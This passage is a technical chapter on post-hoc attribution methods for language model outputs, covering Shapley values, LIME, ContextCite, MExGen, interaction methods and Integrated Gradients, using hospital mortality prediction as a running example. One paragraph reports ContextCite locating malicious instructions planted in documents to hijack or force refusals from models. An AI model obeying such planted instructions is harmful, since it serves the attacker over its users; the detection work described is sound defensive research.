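# Post-hoc explanations of language model outputs and what they show about causes in text data

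## What is being explained, and what counts as a cause

A post-hoc explanation of a language model's output is an account of what led to that output, worked out afterwards and without changing the model. Developers want such accounts when a model invents a fact in a summary, and safety researchers want them when a model writes something harmful. Researchers also apply the same methods to collections of texts, such as hospital notes or forum posts, hoping to learn what causes the events the texts record. This last use requires much more than the others, and treating them as the same task causes a good deal of confusion.

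Hospital notes are a convenient running example. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, the discharge summaries of cancer patients from a Boston hospital and had it predict whether each patient would die within 90 days. The 14,164 records covered 11 types of cancer, and in about 16% of them the patient died within that time.

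### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one of them (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. For a prompt x and an answer of three tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

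p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

and longer answers just add factors. From the second factor on, the model's own earlier tokens stand to the right of the bar, among the inputs. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, draws the consequence: since each generated token is both an output and an input, "explaining the output" is really several different requests. Someone might want to know why one token came next given everything before it, or how the prompt shaped the answer as a whole.

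The mortality study shows the mechanism on a small scale. The researchers asked for the word POSITIVE if the patient was likely to survive and NEGATIVE otherwise, and they started the model's reply for it with the words "The correct answer is". Qwen3-8B never produced the answer word straight away. It always put a quotation mark or some formatting asterisks first, and those characters then became part of the input for the step that mattered. At that step Zhan and colleagues read off the probabilities of the two answers and computed a risk score:

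risk score = P(NEGATIVE) / (P(NEGATIVE) + P(POSITIVE))

If the model gives NEGATIVE a probability of 0.6 and POSITIVE 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.75. The score, which uses only the patient's own summary, ranks patients rather well. Averaged over the cancers, a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor about 86% of the time. But the score is a poor estimate of the probability of death, because the same prompt put 36% of patients above 0.5, more than twice the share who died. Most of the methods below are meant to explain this kind of score, a single number attached to a single output.

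### Explanations after the fact

*BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text tasks, includes a prompt that asks whether a patient will die during the current hospital stay. The model must answer Yes or No without explanation, so anyone who wants to know why it answered Yes has to find out afterwards. The alternative is to design a model so that people can follow how it works, which Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025) call intrinsic interpretability in *LLMs for Explainable AI*.

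Bilal and colleagues also divide post-hoc explanations into local and global ones, with a spam filter as their example. A local explanation concerns one email, which the filter flagged because it contained "claim your prize" and many links. A global explanation concerns the filter's behaviour over all emails, for instance that words like "free" and "winner" generally push it towards spam. Neither kind can replace the other. A word that raised the score of one hospital note may have done so only because of the sentence around it, and an average over thousands of notes can be close to zero for a word that strongly affects a few of them. Local explanations can also be unstable, because a slight edit to the input may change the explanation a lot without changing the prediction.

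An explanation can be convincing without being right about the model. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. Suppose a patient gets a high risk score and the explanation cites metastatic disease and weight loss. An oncologist would find this convincing even if the score had come from a formatting quirk in the note. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, cites two studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing, as when it accurately describes the bad reasons behind a bad answer, which is what someone debugging a model needs.

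Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no record of the true reasons to check against. Researchers instead use proxies, such as deleting the words an explanation picks out and seeing whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that different proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that work on hallucination often uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean how closely an output sticks to what the user supplied.

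### Causes, with a sprinkler for an example

Claims about what "drives" an output are causal, and so are claims about what makes patients die. Both use the same vocabulary, which a simple example about a wet road can introduce. *On the Independencies Hidden in the Structure of a Probabilistic Logic Program* (2023) gives a version in which the season affects both whether it rains and whether a weather sensor switches on a sprinkler by the road. Rain and the sprinkler each make the road wet, and a wet road is more likely to be slippery.

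A *causal graph* shows this with arrows from direct causes to their effects: season → rain, season → sprinkler, rain → wet road, sprinkler → wet road, wet road → slippery road. A route along the arrows, such as sprinkler → wet road → slippery road, is a *causal pathway*. The wet road is a *mediator* on this pathway, because if someone dries the road by hand, the sprinkler no longer makes it slippery. The season is a *confounder* for the sprinkler and the rain because it influences both. A cause is direct only relative to the items in the graph, so adding "water on the tarmac" as a separate item would split one arrow into two.

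An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as breaking the arrows in a causal graph that point into that variable and leaving every other arrow in place. The usual notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(X = x). For example, P(rain | sprinkler = on) is the chance of rain on days when you find the sprinkler running, whereas P(rain | do(sprinkler = on)) is the chance of rain if you turn it on yourself.

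An example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. Suppose half of all days fall in a dry season and the rest in a rainy season. It rains on 10% of dry-season days and 70% of rainy-season days. The sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 10% of rainy-season days, and within each season, whether it runs is independent of whether it rains. The road is wet whenever it rains or the sprinkler runs.

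| | Found on | Found off | Set on | Set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 17% | 59% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of a wet road | 100% | 59% | 100% | 40% |

Confounding can make an effect appear where there is none, and it can hide part of a real one. Someone who only observed the sprinkler would think it prevents rain, although it has no effect on rain. They would also underestimate its effect on the road, because the difference between on and off is 41 percentage points by observation and 60 by intervention.

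If the season is recorded, we can get the right answer without touching the sprinkler by comparing days within each season and then averaging over the seasons: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%. This works only if season is the only confounder. If there is another one missing from the records, the calculation still produces a number, but we can't tell from the number that it is wrong. Researchers therefore prefer to randomise where they can. When a coin flip decides who gets a drug, nothing else influences who gets it, including factors nobody has thought of.

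### Three questions about one prediction

When a model gives a patient's discharge summary a high risk score, one person may ask which part of the input changed the output. Another may ask which parts of the model carried that change. A doctor is more likely to ask what causes patients like this one to die. These questions are about different things and require different kinds of evidence, and an answer to one rarely answers another.

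The question *What in the input changed the output?* is about an effect on the model, and an experiment can answer it. Zhan and colleagues ran the same patients' notes with two versions of the instructions, the shorter of which didn't explain what POSITIVE and NEGATIVE meant. The model predicted death for 69% of patients with the shorter version and 36% with the fuller one. When they put the notes and outcomes of five randomly drawn patients before the fuller prompt, the figure fell to 18%. Among those random draws, the more deaths the examples included, the further the model's answer for the target patient moved towards death. Chance alone decided how many deaths appeared, so this is clear evidence that they caused the shift. The effect is only on the model, since another patient's death reported in the prompt doesn't change the target patient's own chance of survival.

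*Which internal parts carried the change?* For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every layer. Zhan and colleagues found that the model's answer was very nearly a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer. They trained a simple classifier to predict the recorded deaths from those numbers. When the prompt included five similar patients' notes, the model's answers ranked patients correctly about 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for the classifier using hidden states from the same prompt. One reading is that the hidden states kept much of the information about the patient, but the model used it less well than the classifier did when producing its answer. However, those hidden states also contained traces of the examples and their outcomes.

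To show that a model uses information in its hidden states, one has to change those states, because information can be readable there without being used. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, took internal numbers that a model had computed for the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them while the model was describing an imaginary patient with multiple sclerosis, a condition for which it had almost always written about women. When they scaled the inserted numbers up by a factor of two or more, every patient the model described was male. Similar insertions also influenced the model's judgements of depression risk from hospital notes with the gendered words removed. They had found places in the model that carry gender, but this is not evidence about why depression is more common in women.

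*What causes the outcome that the texts record?* This question is about an effect in the world, not the model's output. The summaries state where each patient went after discharge, and in the lung cancer group 103 of the 121 patients who went to hospice died within 90 days. Any sensible predictor would use hospice discharge to predict death. But doctors refer patients to hospice because they expect them to die soon, so advanced illness leads to both the referral and the death. The 103 deaths are therefore weak evidence about whether hospice care itself lengthens or shortens life.

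Anyone can run a model on the same note with and without a word and see both results, whereas a patient either gets a treatment or doesn't. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference* that, for this reason, the effect on a single individual generally cannot be determined. Researchers instead estimate averages over a population, either by randomising or by assuming that they have measured all the confounders, an assumption they still need however many times they rerun the model.

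### Why people move from the model to the world

Without any labelled examples, Qwen3-8B ranked cancer patients about as well as ordinary classifiers trained on several hundred or more labelled records for each cancer. It must have learned something about which patients die. Readers may understandably expect this to be medical knowledge, and be tempted to treat a fact about the model as a fact about patients.

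A model can predict well using only associations, including ones that would be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the 1990s that trained models to predict death from pneumonia, to help decide whom to admit to hospital. One of the models learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The records did show this pattern, because patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In the terms above, intensive care was a mediator between asthma and survival. An explanation that named asthma as a reason for a low risk score would have been faithful to the model and true to the records, but a hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of it would have denied them the care that lowered their risk. The project's most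 accurate models were neural networks, and the researchers decided against using them on patients because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they had learned.

The field's language blurs the difference between explaining a model and explaining its data. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, for example, defines interpretation as extracting knowledge about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives the example of an algorithm that assesses people's risk of long-term unemployment. An explanation lists "56+" as a reason for a high-risk assessment, and the official who reads it is likely to conclude that being over 56 causes long-term unemployment, which may not be true. Researchers make the same mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that score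 each part of an input, found published papers that read such scores as showing what matters for the underlying phenomenon. A causal reading is legitimate under some conditions, but they include already having the right causal graph, and anyone who has that has already done most of the causal analysis without the model.

Changing a word in a patient's note is also different from changing the patient. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that in the real world, changing one feature may change another. If "45-year-old" is edited to "85-year-old", the rest of the note still describes the history and blood tests of a 45-year-old. The edit is a useful measure of how the model responds to a stated age.

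van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, made edits of exactly this sort to 9,829 hospital admission notes and gave them to three models trained on the same task with the same notes. The models were almost equally good at predicting death in hospital, with ranking scores of 84.3%, 84.0% and 82.6%. One of them ignored age almost entirely until the note gave it as over 90. Another raised its estimate a little for patients over 60 and more steeply past 90, and the third followed the ups and downs of the death rate by age in the training data. Someone who took a model's response to age for the effect of age on dying would have got three different answers, depending on which model they happened to pick.

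## Scoring parts of the prompt by removing them

A simple way to find out what a sentence in a prompt did is to delete it, run the model again and compare the results. Doing this for every sentence produces an *attribution*, a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a chosen output. The scores break down a single number, the *explained score*, such as the probability of the answer the model originally gave. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can only query. The main choices are which parts to delete together and how to turn the results into scores.

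### Two sentences with the same news

Suppose a model reads a short hospital note and answers the question "Has the cancer spread?" Sentence A of the note reports metastases in the liver. Sentence B mentions stage IV disease, which is also enough to answer the question, and sentence C is about the patient's sister. The model answers "Yes" with probability 0.9 if the note contains A, B or both, and 0.1 otherwise. This probability is the score to explain, and the amount to explain is 0.8, the difference between the scores for the full note and an empty one.

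*Leave-one-out* scores each part by how much the explained score drops when only that part is removed. If A is removed, B still supplies the answer, so the probability stays at 0.9 and A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason, and so does C. Each zero correctly describes the effect of one deletion, but a reader who took the scores as a list of what mattered would conclude that nothing in the note did.

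Lloyd Shapley proposed the *Shapley value* in game theory in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. To score the sentences in a note, we add them to an empty note one at a time, in random order, and credit each with the change it makes to the probability. A sentence's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders. Whichever of A and B comes first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other then adds nothing. A comes before B in half of the orders, so A and B get 0.4 each and C gets zero. The scores add up to 0.8.

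In general, write v(S) for the explained score when only the parts in the set S are present. With n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. For A there are four such sets: the empty set with weight 1/3, {B} with 1/6, {C} with 1/6, and {B, C} with 1/3. A adds 0.8 to the empty set and to {C}, and nothing to the other two, so its value is (1/3 + 1/6) × 0.8 = 0.4.

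Shapley proved that no other formula meets four conditions, which people often call fairness conditions:

- The scores add up to the difference between the full input and the empty one.
- Two parts that make the same difference to every set of other parts get the same score.
- A part that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If the explained score is the sum of two other scores, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two.

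Leave-one-out meets all of these except the first. The last is useful for generated text because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the Shapley values for each token can be added up to get those for the whole answer.

Shapley values divide the total fairly, but they can still fail to show how the parts work together. Suppose the model instead needs both A and B, so the probability is 0.9 only when both are present. Leave-one-out now gives them 0.8 each, which adds up to twice the total there is to explain. The Shapley values are still 0.4, 0.4 and zero, so you can't tell from them alone whether deleting A would change the answer.

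### Estimating the scores from samples

Computing exact Shapley values requires the score being explained for every set of parts, and the number of sets doubles with each additional part. A prompt with three sentences has 8 sets, and one with 20 has more than a million. In practice, people run the model on a sample of the sets and fit a simple formula to the results.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a weighted sum. It deletes random sets of parts and records the explained score each time. It then looks for one weight per part such that adding up the weights of the parts present comes as close as possible to the recorded scores. Samples closer to the original input count for more in the fit. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published a year later, covers several ways of estimating Shapley values. One of them, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a particular rule for how much each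 sample counts. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, give the rule for a sample that keeps k of d parts:

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of d. Swapping k and d − k doesn't change the result, so a 20-sentence prompt cut to one sentence gets the same weight as the same prompt with one sentence removed.

The main weakness of this approach is that its scores mix the effect of losing information with the effect of making the text strange. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote to be read whole, so a note with 19 of its 20 sentences missing, or with every second word gone, may be unlike their usual input. That strangeness alone could lower the probability of the answer.

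### Long prompts and outputs made of text

For a classifier, the obvious score to explain is the probability of the chosen class. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on applying these methods to language models, treats each generated token as a classification with the whole vocabulary as its classes. This works, but it produces a score for every pair of input and output tokens, so a 1,000-token note with a 100-token summary would have 100,000 scores. According to the post, computing Shapley values takes a couple of hundred model calls or more, and some commercial models don't return probabilities.

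*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, a method for dealing with these problems. MExGen uses a grammar parser to split the prompt into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words, and users can exclude parts they don't want scored, such as the question. It then deletes some of the units, runs the model on what is left, and converts each output into a number.

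If the model's probabilities are available, the number is the average log-probability, per token, of the original output given the shortened prompt. The model doesn't have to write anything new. If only text is available, the model writes a new output, and MExGen measures how similar it is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five measures:

- the similarity of the two texts' *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers by which a model represents a piece of text
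- BERTScore, which matches the two texts token by token, also using embeddings
- two measures of how probable the original output is under a second language model that has just read the new one
- the judgement of a model trained to decide whether one text implies another.

Their example is a question about where Beyoncé was born, with the original answer "She was born and raised in Houston". Removing "and raised" from the prompt changes the answer to "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4. Removing everything about Houston changes it to "Not in the context", which scores 0.01.

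MExGen turns these numbers into scores using leave-one-out or one of two methods that are related to LIME and SHAP but need less computation. C-LIME runs the model about five to ten times per unit and deletes at most two or three units at once, whereas LIME by default takes thousands of samples regardless of the text's length. L-SHAP averages over sets, as Shapley values do, but the sets differ only in which of a unit's nearest neighbours they include. MExGen first scores whole sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again. For question answering, the researchers split only the top sentence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used the same procedure, with L-SHAP, to explain answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

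These shortcuts work less well when a prompt repeats itself. For the larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split. In the hospital note, leave-one-out would give A and B zero each, so neither would rank above the sentence about the sister. L-SHAP doesn't help if A and B are far apart, because it never deletes them together.

To test the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring units first, up to 20% of the prompt's tokens, and measured how much the output changed as they did so. A larger area under the curve of these changes means the method found parts whose removal changes the output more. The main comparison was with PartitionSHAP, a method in the SHAP software library for long texts. XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail are collections of news articles. The figures are comparable only within a row.

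| Model and task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, summaries of XSUM articles | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Flan-UL2, summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, questions about a paragraph | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

PartitionSHAP did best in only one of eight combinations of model and task. Plain leave-one-out was never far behind the best method. Repetition may not be a big problem in news articles, although the other two versions of MExGen also delete so few units at once that they might have missed it. MExGen also beat the models' own rankings of which parts had mattered most. On the XSUM articles, with log-probabilities available, its area was twice that of Granite-3.3-8B's own ranking (19.0 against 9.5), but the margin was small for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on the CNN/Daily Mail articles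 (14.1 against 13.5).

The importance assigned to each part of a prompt depended on the score being explained. For DistilBART's summaries of XSUM articles, the five text-only measures ranked the parts fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.95. Their rankings correlated less with the one from log-probabilities, at 0.43 to 0.58. An auditor who can see only a model's text may therefore get a noticeably different explanation from a developer who can see its probabilities.

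Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations of DistilBART's summaries to 88 people at a large technology company who work with language models. Asked which explanation better described how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose the one based on BERTScore and 35% the one based on log-probabilities. They rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally well on the deletion test. They had no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, although PartitionSHAP had done much worse on that test. The participants were judging plausibility, since nothing they saw could show what the model had relied on.

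### Fitting a weighted sum to random deletions

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, needs far fewer runs and makes much larger deletions. It removes each sentence of the prompt at random with probability 1/2. For each shortened prompt, it computes the probability p of the original response and converts it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. After 32 or more runs, it fits a weighted sum to these log-odds using Lasso, a form of regression that sets many of the weights to exactly zero, and uses each sentence's weight as its score.

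Lasso keeps the number of runs low. If the response depends on only a few sentences, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of those sentences, and only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough to find the two sentences responsible. Deleting both had about the same effect as the two separate deletions added together, so a weighted sum describes this case well. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks (two kinds of question answering, and news summaries), ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out. Its fit also picked out more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP's, especially when runs were few.

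The researchers also used ContextCite to find malicious instructions hidden in a document. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the planted text had the highest score 90 times. In a test with Phi-3-mini, they planted a string designed to make the model refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to one of the article's own sentences, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise the article even without the planted string.

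These scores measure how much a sentence in the prompt affects the response, not whether it supports the response as a citation should. If a model learned a fact in training and would have stated it anyway, a sentence in the prompt that supports the fact gets a low score. A sentence that the model misread can get a high score even though it supports nothing in the response. Someone checking whether a summary is accurate therefore still has to read the high-scoring sentences to see whether they support it.

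Repetition causes trouble here too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the weighted sum to fit badly when many sentences contain the same information, because the response then changes only if all of them are missing. For the hospital note where either sentence is enough, an ordinary fit to all eight combinations gives A and B about 2.2 each in log-odds, so it identifies both. But it predicts a probability of 0.25 with neither sentence, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both, when the true figures are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Users can detect this problem by leaving a few random deletions out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict their effects.

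### Scoring combinations

Some meanings depend on a combination of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", from a film review. Methods that score words one by one treat "never" and "fails" as positive, although the two words make the sentence positive only in combination.

An *interaction* score is a separate score for a combination. In the hospital note, let a be 1 if sentence A is present and 0 if not, and likewise b for B. When either sentence is enough, the probability of "Yes" is

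0.1 + 0.8a + 0.8b − 0.8ab

and when the model needs both it is 0.1 + 0.8ab. The term with ab belongs to the pair. It is negative if the sentences repeat each other and positive if each needs the other, which is the difference that the Shapley values failed to show.

The difficulty is that 100 sentences form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. SPEX can handle about 1,000 parts by assuming that only a few combinations matter and choosing its deletions so as to find them efficiently. Even so, it needs about 20,000 runs for 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, brought this down by a factor of about ten, in four steps:

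1. Mask random sets of parts and record the language model's explained score each time.
2. Train a cheap stand-in to predict that score from which parts were present. The stand-in is a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before.
3. Rewrite the trees as a sum of terms, one for each combination of parts, and keep only the largest. About 200 terms were enough in their tests.
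4. If it improves the predictions, fit the sizes of those terms once more to the recorded scores.

Decision trees suit the task because influential combinations tend to contain smaller influential ones. When Butler and colleagues removed one part from each of the strongest combinations, more than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations were also among the strongest.

The tests of ProxySPEX included film reviews of 256 to 512 words and questions about articles of 64 to 128 sentences. ProxySPEX predicted the effects of new random deletions about 15 to 25% better than Lasso, and it kept improving with more runs after Lasso had levelled off. But it still needs many runs. For a prompt of 98 sentences, the formula used in the tests gives between 1,300 and 5,200, compared with ContextCite's 32. A smaller language model can also serve as the stand-in. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses one to reduce the computation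 needed for leave-one-out, but smaller stand-ins gave scores that matched those of the original model less well.

### Prompts with pieces missing

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Deleting single words makes the problem worse. Without "denies", "Patient denies chest pain" becomes "Patient chest pain", which reads as if the patient has the symptom, so the score measures the effect of a false statement.

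One remedy is to delete whole sentences and only a few at a time, as MExGen does, so that what remains is close to ordinary text. But when a prompt repeats information, the effect of that information is visible only if every copy is deleted at once, so this approach tends to miss it. Deleting half the sentences will detect the effect, but the scores then depend on how the model behaves on very odd text. I know of no setting that avoids both problems.

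Another remedy is to replace words instead of deleting them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues filled the gaps with words suggested by BERT, an older language model trained to guess missing words, and found no measurable benefit over leaving the gaps empty. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* discusses swapping a place name for other place names. The sentence stays plausible, but the score then measures the effect of naming this town rather than another, instead of the effect of naming a town at all, which deletion measures. Causal versions of Shapley values use a causal graph to help choose the replacements.

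Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, score tokens by replacing them, using only the model's text output. They swap each token for those with the most similar embeddings. Because a model that samples its words can give different answers to the same prompt, one changed answer is weak evidence that the swap mattered. They therefore collect many answers to both the original and the altered prompt, and compare how similar the original answers are to each other with how similar they are to the new ones. A statistical test then checks whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. In one example, a request for legal advice, the answers depended on the name of the person involved, which should have made no difference.

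This method measures sensitivity to small changes in wording. A word whose neighbours are near-synonyms could get a low score even if deleting it would change the answer completely. Rauba and colleagues give worked examples and test their own settings but don't compare their method with others, so it is hard to say how much the more natural prompts help.

People can also choose the units themselves. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users mark the phrases to score. The tool then runs Kernel SHAP on those phrases, with ten responses to each altered prompt. The score it explains is the share of responses that contain, for example, "no". In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. Scoring whole sentences located the reason only roughly. Separating out phrases such as "signature and only dish" made the reason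 clear: the restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer won't eat raw meat. The score on a deletion test rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Some of that gain is expected, because the test can delete the decisive words sooner when the units are smaller.

In the user study, ten people made explanations with the tool, and four machine learning specialists compared them with automatic ones. The specialists found the human-made explanation most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. The study was small and measured how helpful the explanations seemed. Phrases chosen by hand are easier to interpret, but Kernel SHAP still deletes them in random combinations, and the model still answers from the remaining text.

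## Scores from gradients and attention weights

Deletion methods need only a model's outputs. Anyone who also has its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate how the output depends on each token without editing the text. A gradient shows how the score being explained would change if the input changed slightly. Attention weights, which the model computes while producing its output, show how it mixes information from different tokens.

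### What a gradient says about a token

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A *gradient* is the rate at which the score being explained changes as one of those numbers changes, with everything else held fixed. If the gradient is 3, raising the number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Software computes gradients by working backwards from the output through the layers, and one such *backward pass* gives the gradients for every token in the prompt.

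To get a single score per token, people either add up the sizes of its gradients or multiply each gradient by the corresponding input value and add the products. If the model were a weighted sum of its inputs, each product would be exactly that input's contribution. Language models are far from weighted sums, and the gradient can be close to zero for a token that matters a lot.

A gradient can be zero even when the score depends on the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would drop from 1 to 0 if x were 0. This flattening is called saturation, and probabilities are prone to it. The gradient of a probability p with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but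 only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Explaining the log-odds instead of the probability removes this source of saturation, but functions inside the network can still have flat regions.

Repetition has the same effect. In the hospital note where either sentence A or B is enough for the model to answer "Yes", the probability of that answer was 0.1 + 0.8a + 0.8b − 0.8ab. If we let a and b take any value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), the gradient for a is 0.8(1 − b). When both sentences are present, the gradients for a and b are both zero, so plain gradients miss both sentences, just as leave-one-out did.

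### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to average the gradient over a path instead of reading it at one point. The path starts at a *baseline*, an input meant to contain no information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input. Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline and F for the explained score. The points on the path are x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1, and the score of the i-th input number is

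IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the first bracket is the distance from the baseline to the input. For the function that flattens at 1, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which equals the full change in the function's output.

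The scores always add up in this way. When α grows by a small amount dα, each xᵢ moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, so F changes by the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ × dα over all the inputs. Adding these small changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F on one side and the sum of the scores on the other:

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called *completeness*. We can check it on the hospital note, with both dials at 0 for the baseline and at 1 for the input. Along the path, a and b both equal α, so each gradient is 0.8(1 − α), which averages 0.4. Each dial moves by 1, so A and B score 0.4 each. The scores sum to 0.8, which equals the rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

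Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. With 20 evenly spaced points, ending at the input, each sentence in the note gets 0.38 and the total is 5% too low. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off. But Nguyen found large errors even with many points in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks.

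In the hospital note, the Integrated Gradients scores equal the Shapley values, but the two methods can disagree. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1 because x₁ is the smaller input along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 0.5 because, in either order, the output rises only when the second input is changed from its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

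They also proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such proofs start by fixing the class of methods and the path, so they can't show that someone with a different question should use this method.

### Paths between words

A black picture is a natural baseline for an image, and the points between the two are darker versions of that image. Text has no equally natural baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros, which isn't the embedding of any word, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three other options: the token that marks a gap, the token that pads short texts, and the average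 of all embeddings. The choice of baseline changes what a word's score measures. With the average embedding, the score measures how the word differs from a typical word, not the effect of removing it.

The path is also a problem because the point halfway between the embedding of "metastases" and a row of zeros usually doesn't correspond to a word, and the model never saw such a point in training. Its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real text. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) therefore bend the path so that it passes close to real words. At each step they choose a nearby word from the vocabulary, then adjust its embedding so that every coordinate keeps moving steadily towards the baseline, and completeness still holds.

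They tested this on three older language models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using three collections of reviews. The table gives the average drop in the probability of the predicted class, in percentage points, when they removed the 20% of words with the highest scores. A larger drop is better. The last column is for the version of their method that did better on average.

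| Model | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Path near real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| BERT | 16 | 18 | 26 |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 20 | 19 |

Averaging gradients over a path clearly helped DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Bending the path brought it closer to real words and helped two of the models. RoBERTa's path also moved closer to real words, but its results were slightly worse on all three datasets, so distance from real words is evidently only part of the problem.

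*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) raises a different objection to the usual path, which fades every word at once and so gives the model sentences made entirely of partly faded words. It proposes moving one word at a time from the mask token baseline while the others stay intact. But completeness then applies to each word separately, so a word's total score equals the change in output from replacing it with the mask token. This is the word's leave-one-out score, which has the same problem when words repeat each other.

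### HETA

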